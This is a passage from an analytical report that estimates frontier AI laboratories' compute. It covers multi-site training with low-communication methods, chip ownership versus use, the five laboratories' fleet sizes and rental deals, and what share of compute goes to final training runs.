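Microsoft also says that the fiber increased its overall mileage by more than 25% in one year. If the increase was 120,000 miles, Microsoft previously had less than 480,000. Data Center Frontier applies the same percentage to Microsoft's AI network alone, which would make that network much larger than if most of the older fiber served the ordinary cloud. In either case, Microsoft's fiber mileage grew far more slowly than the computing power of the largest data centers, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Computing power can grow that much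 faster because a company can use spare fibers and better equipment to add bandwidth without adding miles.

Contracts with companies such as Lumen and Zayo cover only part of the market, because the largest cloud companies prefer to build their own networks. Sales of the equipment at the ends of the cables, from suppliers such as Ciena, Nokia and Cisco, should be a better guide to capacity in use. But these suppliers also have many customers outside the cloud industry, and in 2024 Patel and colleagues thought that demand from those customers might be about to recover. A recovery would raise equipment sales even if nobody trained a model across sites.

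Permits are more useful than sales totals because they can show which places a cable route connects. A permit for cable between two AI campuses, combined with information about the equipment at each end, would be good evidence that the sites could share a training run, though it would not show whether they did.

### Multi-site runs at Google and Microsoft

Patel and colleagues say that Google had already trained Gemini 1 Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centers before Patel made his claim about Microsoft and OpenAI. They also say that Google uses software called MegaScaler to divide a synchronous run among campuses in the same region. Three of Google's sites around Omaha are about 15 miles apart, and the one in Lincoln is about 50 miles away, so the round-trip delay is less than a millisecond. The open question in 2024 was therefore whether a developer could train efficiently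 across regions hundreds of miles apart.

Microsoft claims that its network is designed to run one training job across several sites. One of its managers described the Fairwater sites as "a network of sites supporting that one job", and Nadella said that a training job could combine the chips in Atlanta and Wisconsin. Microsoft's two articles describe what the network makes possible, but neither names a model trained this way. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in presenting its sites as one machine.

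The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft announced the link the following month. ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026), a report in a Russian trade publication, dates the completion of the Wisconsin data center to June 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate of 450,000 H100e there in May implies that some of the site was running before the official opening. A joint run in late 2025 could have used only whatever part of the Wisconsin site was ready by then.

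Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud and AI business, said during Dwarkesh Patel's visit that another Fairwater building near the Atlanta site would join the same "one petabit network". That is a fifth of the bandwidth Patel and colleagues expected between campuses in the same region. If one petabit per second is the total bandwidth between the buildings, sending 400 terabytes would take 3.2 seconds even between these nearby buildings. Guthrie gave no speed for the longer link to Wisconsin.

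The gain from connecting the sites depends on how much efficiency the run loses. With a 20% loss, a joint run on the two campuses' 1.2 million H100e would perform like 960,000 on one site. With a 50% loss, it would perform like 600,000, fewer than the 769,000 at Atlanta alone. The joint run is faster only if the loss is below about 36%. Above that, Microsoft would do better to train on one site and use the other for experiments, data generation or inference.

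### Training with much less communication

Google DeepMind has published a method, called DiLoCo, that lets distant sites exchange data far less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the original method and a newer version. In the original, each group of chips, called a learner, holds a complete copy of the model. It trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. The system then measures how far each learner's parameters have moved and averages the changes over all M learners:

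average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum of (parameters H steps ago − current parameters)

A second, "outer" optimizer uses this average to update the shared model, and every learner continues from the result. The outer optimizer also takes earlier changes into account, which produces a much better model than averaging the parameters alone. Exchanging data every H steps reduces the total traffic by a factor of H.

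DiLoCo doesn't reduce peak traffic, though, because learners still send all the parameters at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep calculating. Its learners still have to advance together, so one slow or broken learner can hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this requirement. A central program collects fragments from a minimum number of learners, gives more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends back the updated fragments. A learner that falls behind can rejoin later.

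*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a method that Google DeepMind used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions with links of only 2–5 gigabits per second. At four bytes per parameter, sending the whole model once over such a link takes between 77 seconds and about three minutes, so waiting for an exchange at every step would leave the chips idle most of the time. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In separate tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1% accuracy on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. In a simulation with eight data centers, it reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

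These results make fiber an even weaker indicator. A link of 5 gigabits per second uses 1/4,000 of the capacity of one 20-terabit fiber pair, and Douillard says existing connections between data centers can roughly supply it. A developer using such a method could train across regions without signing a new fiber contract. So neither the presence nor the absence of large fiber deals proves whether a company trains across sites.

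However, the tests were small by frontier standards. The experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* used on the order of a thousand physical chips, and the results for millions of chips come from simulated hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system with 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. In the simulation, such a system spent 40% of its time on useful work as a single learner and 86% when divided into 16 learners. Developers would want that benefit even at a single site, so a developer's use of the method would not show that its chips were far apart.

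Other groups have trained models over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens with participants who could join and leave freely, and calls this the largest collaborative decentralized pretraining run to date. The participants compressed the data they exchanged by a factor of more than 146. By the parameter formula, the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/80 of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B and 1/1,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

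*Agora* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, in a different way. Each DiLoCo learner needs enough chips to hold a complete copy of the model, whereas Agora splits the layers of each copy among workers connected over the internet. The workers therefore also have to exchange compressed intermediate results, a kind of traffic that developers normally keep within one site. This worked for a small model, but workers would have to exchange far more data to train a frontier model.

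Large laboratories have much better links than these internet projects, so bandwidth is a smaller problem for them. No one has publicly shown whether infrequent synchronization works as well with 1,000 times more compute, though the laboratories may already know. Patel and colleagues noted in 2024 that publication of methods for keeping large runs going through hardware failures had effectively stopped because those methods had become so valuable. The published runs are therefore a minimum for what developers can do.

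Outsiders estimating training compute can therefore no longer treat the capacity of the largest site as a safe upper limit on a run. A developer may be able to add a second campus at some loss of efficiency, and could in principle use the chips available to it in every region by synchronizing them infrequently. A safe limit has to include all the chips available to the developer during the run, wherever they are and whoever owns them.

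## Who uses the chips: buyers, owners and frontier laboratories

Records of a developer's own purchases omit most of the chips it can use for a training run. Up to four companies can be involved with the same accelerator: a buyer that pays the chip designer, an owner that holds the finished hardware, a renter that pays the owner for access, and an end user that runs its own work on it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that Nvidia's sales records identify only the buyer, which may be a server manufacturer that never runs the chips.

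Microsoft owns some of the chips it uses and rents others. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025) reports that Microsoft committed about $23 billion to Nscale, a British start-up, for access to about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At 2.5 H100e each, that is about 500,000 H100e. Microsoft also rents out some of the capacity it gets from such companies, so the end user could be a laboratory like OpenAI. An analyst who adds up the capacity that Nscale, Microsoft and OpenAI each claim could count the same chips three times.

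Chips are sometimes owned by an entity that exists only to finance them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a financing vehicle that bought Google TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The details are scattered across four other companies' filings.

Epoch AI's ownership data assign rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. By this measure, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none, although they are two of the largest users, so even perfect ownership data would not show how much computing power they use.

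### Five fleets at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute available to five laboratories for research, training and inference. The estimates include chips that a laboratory has rented but left idle. The table gives the medians and 90% intervals for December 2025, with the main evidence for each estimate.

| Laboratory | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
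|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chip counts at its sites |

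Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity over several years. Its capacity tripled from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 ended. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into numbers of chips. Epoch thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI means IT power. It assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix of Nvidia's sales about one quarter earlier.

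The mix matters a great deal. By Epoch's figures, a Hopper chip needs 1,453 W of IT power. A Blackwell chip needs 2,090 W but counts as 2.53 H100e. The 1.9 GW could therefore supply:

- 1,900 MW ÷ 1,453 W ≈ 1.3 million H100e, if every chip were a Hopper
- 1,900 MW ÷ 2,090 W × 2.53 ≈ 2.3 million H100e, if every chip were a Blackwell

OpenAI had both, and Epoch's median of 1.74 million lies between the two. If the 1.9 GW included cooling and power losses, the fleet would be up to 30% smaller.

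### Checking OpenAI's fleet against its spending

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to make a second estimate of 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, 6% below the first.

A fleet size on December 31 should be compared with the rate of spending on that date. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion over the whole of 2025. If its spending grew at a steady percentage rate, it was paying about $24 billion a year by December 31. Epoch's estimate of 1.64 million H100e would then correspond to a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. Dividing the full-year total by that price gives only 1.1 million H100e, which is roughly the average fleet during 2025.

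The agreement between the power and spending estimates is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the two are not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reads the 1.9 GW as IT power partly because this fits the spending estimate better. For the end of 2024, the two methods agree less well, with 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending. Epoch prefers the power estimate because it requires fewer assumptions.

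Nvidia wrote in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so Epoch AI thinks the company is very likely OpenAI. Nvidia doesn't give the amount. A fleet of 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of the 13 million H100e that Epoch thinks Nvidia had sold by then.

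### The other four fleets

Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's compute on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small, and Epoch allows for a larger error in this figure than in OpenAI's figure for itself. Epoch assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about half of the power. Trainium2 delivers about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 980 for Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

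Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's total, but the memo's figure of 1.4 GW for Anthropic is 74% of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and Trainium chips and TPUs are probably cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. Epoch estimates that two Amazon campuses supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e. With the chips Anthropic rents elsewhere, a total above a million H100e is plausible.

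Google's case turns on how it divides its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had 3.4 million running. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. That half includes chips rented to outsiders such as Anthropic, but also most business use of Gemini, which Epoch counts as DeepMind's. The other half includes DeepMind's research and consumer products, along with search and advertising systems. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

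0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46% of Google's running chips

DeepMind would have about 1.0 million H100e with 20% and 40% instead, and 2.4 million with 60% and 80%. The range therefore remains wide even with the finance chief's remark, and it is unclear whether "half" refers to power, money or computing speed. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If half went to the cloud business, only 10% would remain for Gemini's consumer users, search, advertising and everything else. At least one of the two figures is probably wrong, or they measure different things.

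Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e and had perhaps 1.7 million running. Many of those chips run recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch assigns about half of the running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33% to 80%, and calls this estimate "vibe-sy". It also adds about 90,000 H100e to the laboratory's total for cloud capacity that Meta may have begun renting by then.

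SpaceXAI's fleet is the easiest to count because almost all of it was at two sites that the company has described in detail. Colossus 1 had 276,000 H100e, the first phase of Colossus 2 had 278,000, and other sites and cloud contracts added about 60,000. Epoch's documentation gives a median of 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The median is slightly higher than the sum of these figures because the estimate includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running.

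### Which rankings hold

OpenAI's median is the highest, but its lead over DeepMind is too small to mean much. Epoch AI is more confident about other comparisons. It thinks Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, Meta Superintelligence Labs was probably not the leader, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

Some of the intervals behind these claims overlap, but that alone does not make the rankings doubtful. A rough test is to assume that each estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that the errors are independent. OpenAI then has about a 60% chance of having had more compute than DeepMind, a 92% chance of having had more than Anthropic, and a 95% chance of having had more than Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's laboratory has about a 94% chance of having had more than SpaceXAI, but Anthropic has only about a 68% chance of having had more than Meta's laboratory.

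Treating the estimates as independent is only an approximation. If two estimates depend on the same assumption, an error in it moves both in the same direction and doesn't change which is larger. In Epoch's example, the intervals for two companies' shares of Nvidia's total sales may overlap only because nobody knows the total exactly. But a bias in OpenAI's memo about Anthropic would affect only one side of the comparison. Epoch's "almost certainly" also relies on OpenAI having raised about 50% more money in total than Anthropic by 2025.

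### Under half of the world's compute

The medians for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million H100e. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million H100e were running, and the five laboratories used 38% of them. Their share of all 20 million H100e sold was 31%.

With a two-quarter delay, only 12 million were running, and the same 6.1 million would be 51%. But a longer delay would reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, since Epoch derives those from chips sold. Recalculating those two estimates with the low end of Epoch's ranges for running chips lowers the total to about 5.6 million, or 47%. The five laboratories Epoch AI considered therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, though only slightly less if installation was slow. OpenAI alone used about 11% with the shorter delay and 15% with the longer one.

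Nobody has a full account of the rest. Google and Meta had about 2.7 million H100e running outside their frontier laboratories, much of it for recommender systems and cloud customers. Some of Google's cloud chips served Anthropic, so part of this is already in the total for the five. Epoch's other candidates are:

- smaller developers of language models
- companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download
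- models for images, video, biology and robotics

Microsoft and Amazon also have AI laboratories of their own, and Epoch does not know how large their fleets are.

Who uses the chips affects any estimate that starts from chip sales. If cloud companies bought another million H100e for recommender systems, world sales would rise but no frontier laboratory's fleet would grow. The five laboratories' share of the world's stock also changes over time, and in 2025 OpenAI's fleet grew faster than that stock.

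### The Colossus 1 rental

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. This gave Anthropic the use of about 280,000 H100e, though no chips were sold or moved. By mid-2026 the two sites had around 1.4 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million of these remained for SpaceXAI.

SpaceX then agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month, and to rent some capacity to the start-up Reflection AI for $150 million. Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, yet it rents from the owner of a competing laboratory. If the GPUs Google is renting are Blackwells, they equal about 280,000 H100e, and the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour.

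The Anthropic deal has since grown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts it at up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That monthly payment would rent about 940,000 H100e at the price Google pays, or 2.5 million at the $1.70 an hour implied by OpenAI's spending in 2025. The second figure is far more than the roughly 1.75 million across both Colossus sites in late November, so the lower price cannot be right for this deal.

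SpaceXAI and Reflection would be left with roughly half a million H100e, less than a third of what SpaceX owns at the two sites, if Anthropic does pay about as much as Google. Using all of Colossus 2 as the upper limit on SpaceXAI's next training run would then give a figure that is far too high, unless SpaceX had taken chips back from its tenants. SpaceX could do so fairly soon, because either side can end the Anthropic deal with 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

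### Models that a cloud company hosts

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI neither rents nor controls. Epoch AI thinks these chips could increase OpenAI's fleet by up to about 25%, from 1.74 million to about 2.2 million H100e. In an earlier analysis, it gave 50% as an upper bound.

These chips belong in an estimate of how much compute the world uses to run OpenAI's models, but not in an estimate of what OpenAI could train, because OpenAI can't reassign them. The financial case for including them has also weakened, because OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from this business but has received none since it renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft in April 2026.

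Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips and records all the revenue as its own when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude. Epoch therefore includes this capacity in its estimate for Anthropic, and it makes up roughly 10% of the total. Adding another 25% for hosted models, as Epoch suggested in May, would now count some chips twice.

### What share-offering documents add

A company going public in the United States must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with detailed accounts. SpaceX's S-1 confirmed that the two Colossus sites provided about 1 GW, and Epoch AI used the filing's spending figures to set an upper bound on how much cloud capacity SpaceXAI could have been renting. OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially, so the public can't read its filing.

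Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026. A Wall Street Journal report on the draft, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion. That is 7% more than the press figure Epoch used but only 45% of OpenAI's spending, so the filing doesn't explain why Anthropic's share of the spending was so much lower than its apparent share of the power.

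Tom's Hardware found no figures in the filing for gigawatts or for the share of each chip type, so anyone who wants a more recent estimate of the fleet has to convert spending into chips. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports about $10 billion for the third quarter. That $10 billion would pay for an average of 2.7 million H100e over the quarter at $1.70 per H100e-hour, or 1.0 million at $4.50.

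The actual number is probably somewhere in between. Anthropic said that $5 billion of capacity under short-term commitments had cost significantly more than capacity under its multiyear contracts. If all of that spending fell in the third quarter at $4.50 per H100e-hour, and the other $5 billion bought capacity at $1.70, the average fleet was about 1.8 million H100e. This estimate is rough because both prices come from other companies' deals and some of the money went to infrastructure other than chips.

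Anthropic's capital expenditure would have been a very poor guide to its spending on compute. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, about 5% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure. By the end of June it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

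The size of Anthropic's commitments is an even weaker guide to its present fleet. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion as of the amended filing of November 10, with payments due as late as 2045. Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending. This is a large increase, but far smaller than a reader might infer from the total.

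Anthropic may also become harder to classify. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centers, but *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026) explains that outside partners will provide the land and power and run the sites day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Anthropic would control these sites much as an owner does, but the chips would appear in purchase records under another company's name.

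## How a laboratory divides its compute: inference, research and the final run

Most of the compute that a laboratory doesn't use to serve customers goes to experiments, synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another) and models it never releases. Few companies disclose the split, so estimates depend on a handful of leaked or published accounts.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. About $500 million of the R&D money paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

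The totals come from documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which journalists saw. They listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years". Amortizing a cost means recording it in yearly installments, so the amount of research compute OpenAI used in 2024 depends on the number of years. Epoch assumed two, which gives $2 billion of research compute and $5 billion of R&D compute. With four years, R&D compute would be $7 billion, and the share spent on final runs would fall from 9.6% to 6.9%.

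The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year, though OpenAI's later accounts are at least consistent with them. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports total R&D expenses of $7.81 billion for 2024, enough to cover $5 billion of compute as well as salaries.

Epoch had to estimate the cost of the final runs itself. Most of it probably came from GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch assumed that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. The geometric mean of each range gives:

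63,000 H100s × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The run cost $130 million if all three inputs are at the low end and $1.2 billion if all are at the high end. The figure of a tenth could therefore easily be off by a factor of two.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

Data from one company in one year is weak evidence for a general pattern. In January 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish their R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released, allowing for a delay of one quarter.

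| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Both Chinese companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could usually start from an estimate of training compute and work backwards to a cost:

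cost of a run = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A hypothetical model that needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP would take 3.4 million chip-hours to train on H800s at 25% utilization. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $6.7 million, about 5% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending.

Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% utilization for pretraining, lower than usual because of the H800's slower links. For reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, they assumed 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. They calculated the total cost 50,000 times with random values from their ranges. Each calculation applied the same utilization and price to every model, so errors in those two inputs do not cancel across models. Pretraining would cost 2.3 times as much at 15% utilization as at 35%.

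MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but this figure is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs and not the research behind them.

The spending totals have problems too. Epoch AI elsewhere gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, almost the same as Denain and Wu report for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right and MiniMax spent at the same rate in the previous quarter, its share was about 17%. Z.ai's total covers only the computing it bought from other companies, so its true share would be lower than 12.3% if it also did much research on its own hardware.

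Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from others which ideas work and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this explanation, since Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai, also behind the frontier, has a share close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but final runs took less than a quarter of the money at all three.

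### Shares of spending and shares of FLOP

A dollar spent on a final run usually buys more FLOP than a dollar spent on experiments, because developers plan final runs carefully to keep the hardware busy. Experiments leave chips idle between jobs, while researchers debug, and when a run fails. A final run that accounts for a tenth of the spending may therefore not account for a tenth of the FLOP.

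If every chip-hour costs the same, the conversion is:

share of FLOP = s × f ÷ (s × f + (1 − s) × e)

Here s is the final runs' share of spending, f is their utilization and e is the utilization of all other R&D. With s at 10%, f at 40% and e at 20%, final runs account for 18% of the FLOP. If reinforcement learning made up most of a final run, f could fall to 20% or below, and the final runs' share of FLOP would be about equal to their share of spending.

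Chip-hours also differ in cost. According to ServerNews' *Мощность ИИ ЦОД OpenAI утроилась в 2025 году, достигнув 1,9 ГВт*, OpenAI trains its frontier models on its most powerful hardware and runs large-scale inference on cheaper equipment. ServerNews doubts that the difference is great, because the most powerful chips also tend to be the most cost-effective. If OpenAI does train on newer chips, each dollar spent on training buys more arithmetic than the company's average dollar of compute spending.

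### From OpenAI's fleet to its final runs

The 2024 split can be combined with Epoch's fleet estimates to see how much of OpenAI's compute in 2025 plausibly went into released models. The calculation needs five assumptions:

- **Fleet:** OpenAI had 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. These are Epoch AI's median estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power.
- **Growth:** The fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, which gives an average of 897,000 H100e over the year.
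- **Utilization:** All the chips averaged 30% of peak 16-bit speed, including idle time. This is a guess.
- **R&D share:** Half of the compute went to R&D.
- **Final runs:** A tenth of R&D compute went to final runs, as in Epoch's estimate for 2024.

The whole fleet then performed:

897,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.30 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 8.4 × 10^27 FLOP

Half of that is 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP. A tenth of that half, or 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, would have gone to all of OpenAI's final runs together. This is a twentieth of its total compute and slightly less than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 alone.

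Reports on OpenAI's spending imply different R&D shares of compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that inference costs quadrupled in 2025, which would bring them to about $7.2 billion, or 44% of the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute. The Decoder also gives a gross margin of 33% on revenue of $13.1 billion, which implies costs of $8.8 billion. If those costs were all inference, they made up 54% of compute spending. Either estimate would leave about half for R&D. However, Jacobs reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending went to Microsoft. If all of that bought compute, R&D's share was at least 65%.

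The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Final runs in 2025 |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The fleet grew by the same number of chips each month | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| R&D took 65% of the compute | 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Final runs reached 40% utilization | 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Final runs took 22.6% of R&D, as at MiniMax | 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

With all four changes, the total would be 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, still less than a quarter of the fleet's original output. The final runs' share of R&D is the assumption with the largest effect and the least evidence for 2025.

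### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

A developer's fleet can grow while its newest model uses less training compute than the previous one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's fleet nearly doubled between the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, if it grew steadily through the year. Its R&D compute spending was also on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

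Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute to continue the pattern. At 40% utilization, that is about 98 days on 300,000 H100s, which would have been most of OpenAI's fleet in early 2025.

GPT-4.5 had also given OpenAI reason to doubt that a larger pretraining run was the best use of its chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

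Epoch AI's main explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for compute in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made additional post-training far more useful. By Epoch's rough estimate, these methods let a developer cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

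OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or used far more post-training on a smaller model. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments, particularly as Anthropic was ahead in coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch is unsure how much that influenced OpenAI's decision.

The saving could not last long if post-training kept growing. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from $2 million to $200 million in eight months. Adding $20 million of pretraining brings the total to $220 million, more than the original $202 million. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, although a shortage of good training data or tasks could prevent this.

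What is known about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, supports the prediction. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called its training "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". PC Gamer is wrong to describe Huang's figure as a number of server racks, because 100,000 racks with 72 GPUs each would equal about 18 million H100e, almost as much as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025.

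At 2.5 H100e per chip, 100,000 Blackwells equal 250,000 H100e. Running them for 90 days at 40% utilization would use 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP. For GPT-4.5, the geometric means of Epoch's ranges give about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the same utilization, and the high ends give 5.6 × 10^26. GPT-6 Astra would have passed the lower figure after about 31 days and the higher one after 66. Epoch's prediction is therefore probably correct, but it is unconfirmed because neither Huang nor Brockman gave the length of the run in these remarks.

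Brockman's remark also implies that GPT-4.5 used at most 100,000 GPUs, the top of the range Epoch had assumed. It is further evidence that final runs still use a small share of a laboratory's fleet. Even if OpenAI had added no chips in 2026, a run on 250,000 H100e would have used only 14% of its fleet.

### The power behind Claude Mythos

In August 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave similar figures for Anthropic. He told Dwarkesh, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that Anthropic had pretrained Claude Mythos, one of its leading 2026 models, using less than 200 megawatts for about two months.

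OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had about 916,000 H100e per gigawatt. At that ratio, 200 MW supplies 183,000 H100e, and a 60-day run at 40% utilization gives:

183,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The type of chip makes a moderate difference. The estimate would be about 3.1 × 10^26 if Anthropic used only Trainium2 chips and about 5.0 × 10^26 if it used only Blackwells. Extensive use of 8-bit arithmetic could raise any of these figures, while a site well below 200 MW would lower them.

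Patel said that the reinforcement learning that followed used even less, at least at any single site. Dwarkesh suggested that the total including reinforcement learning was probably higher than pretraining alone. Patel replied that the stages ran one after another and that Anthropic never used more than about 200 MW at once. If reinforcement learning also ran for two months at 200 MW and the same utilization, the estimate would double to about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

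At the start of 2026, Anthropic had between 1.4 GW, the figure in OpenAI's memo, and 2 GW, Patel's upper limit. The pretraining run therefore used at most 10–14% of its power. An analyst who assumed that all of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e had been used for Mythos for those two months would have estimated 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than six times Patel's figure.

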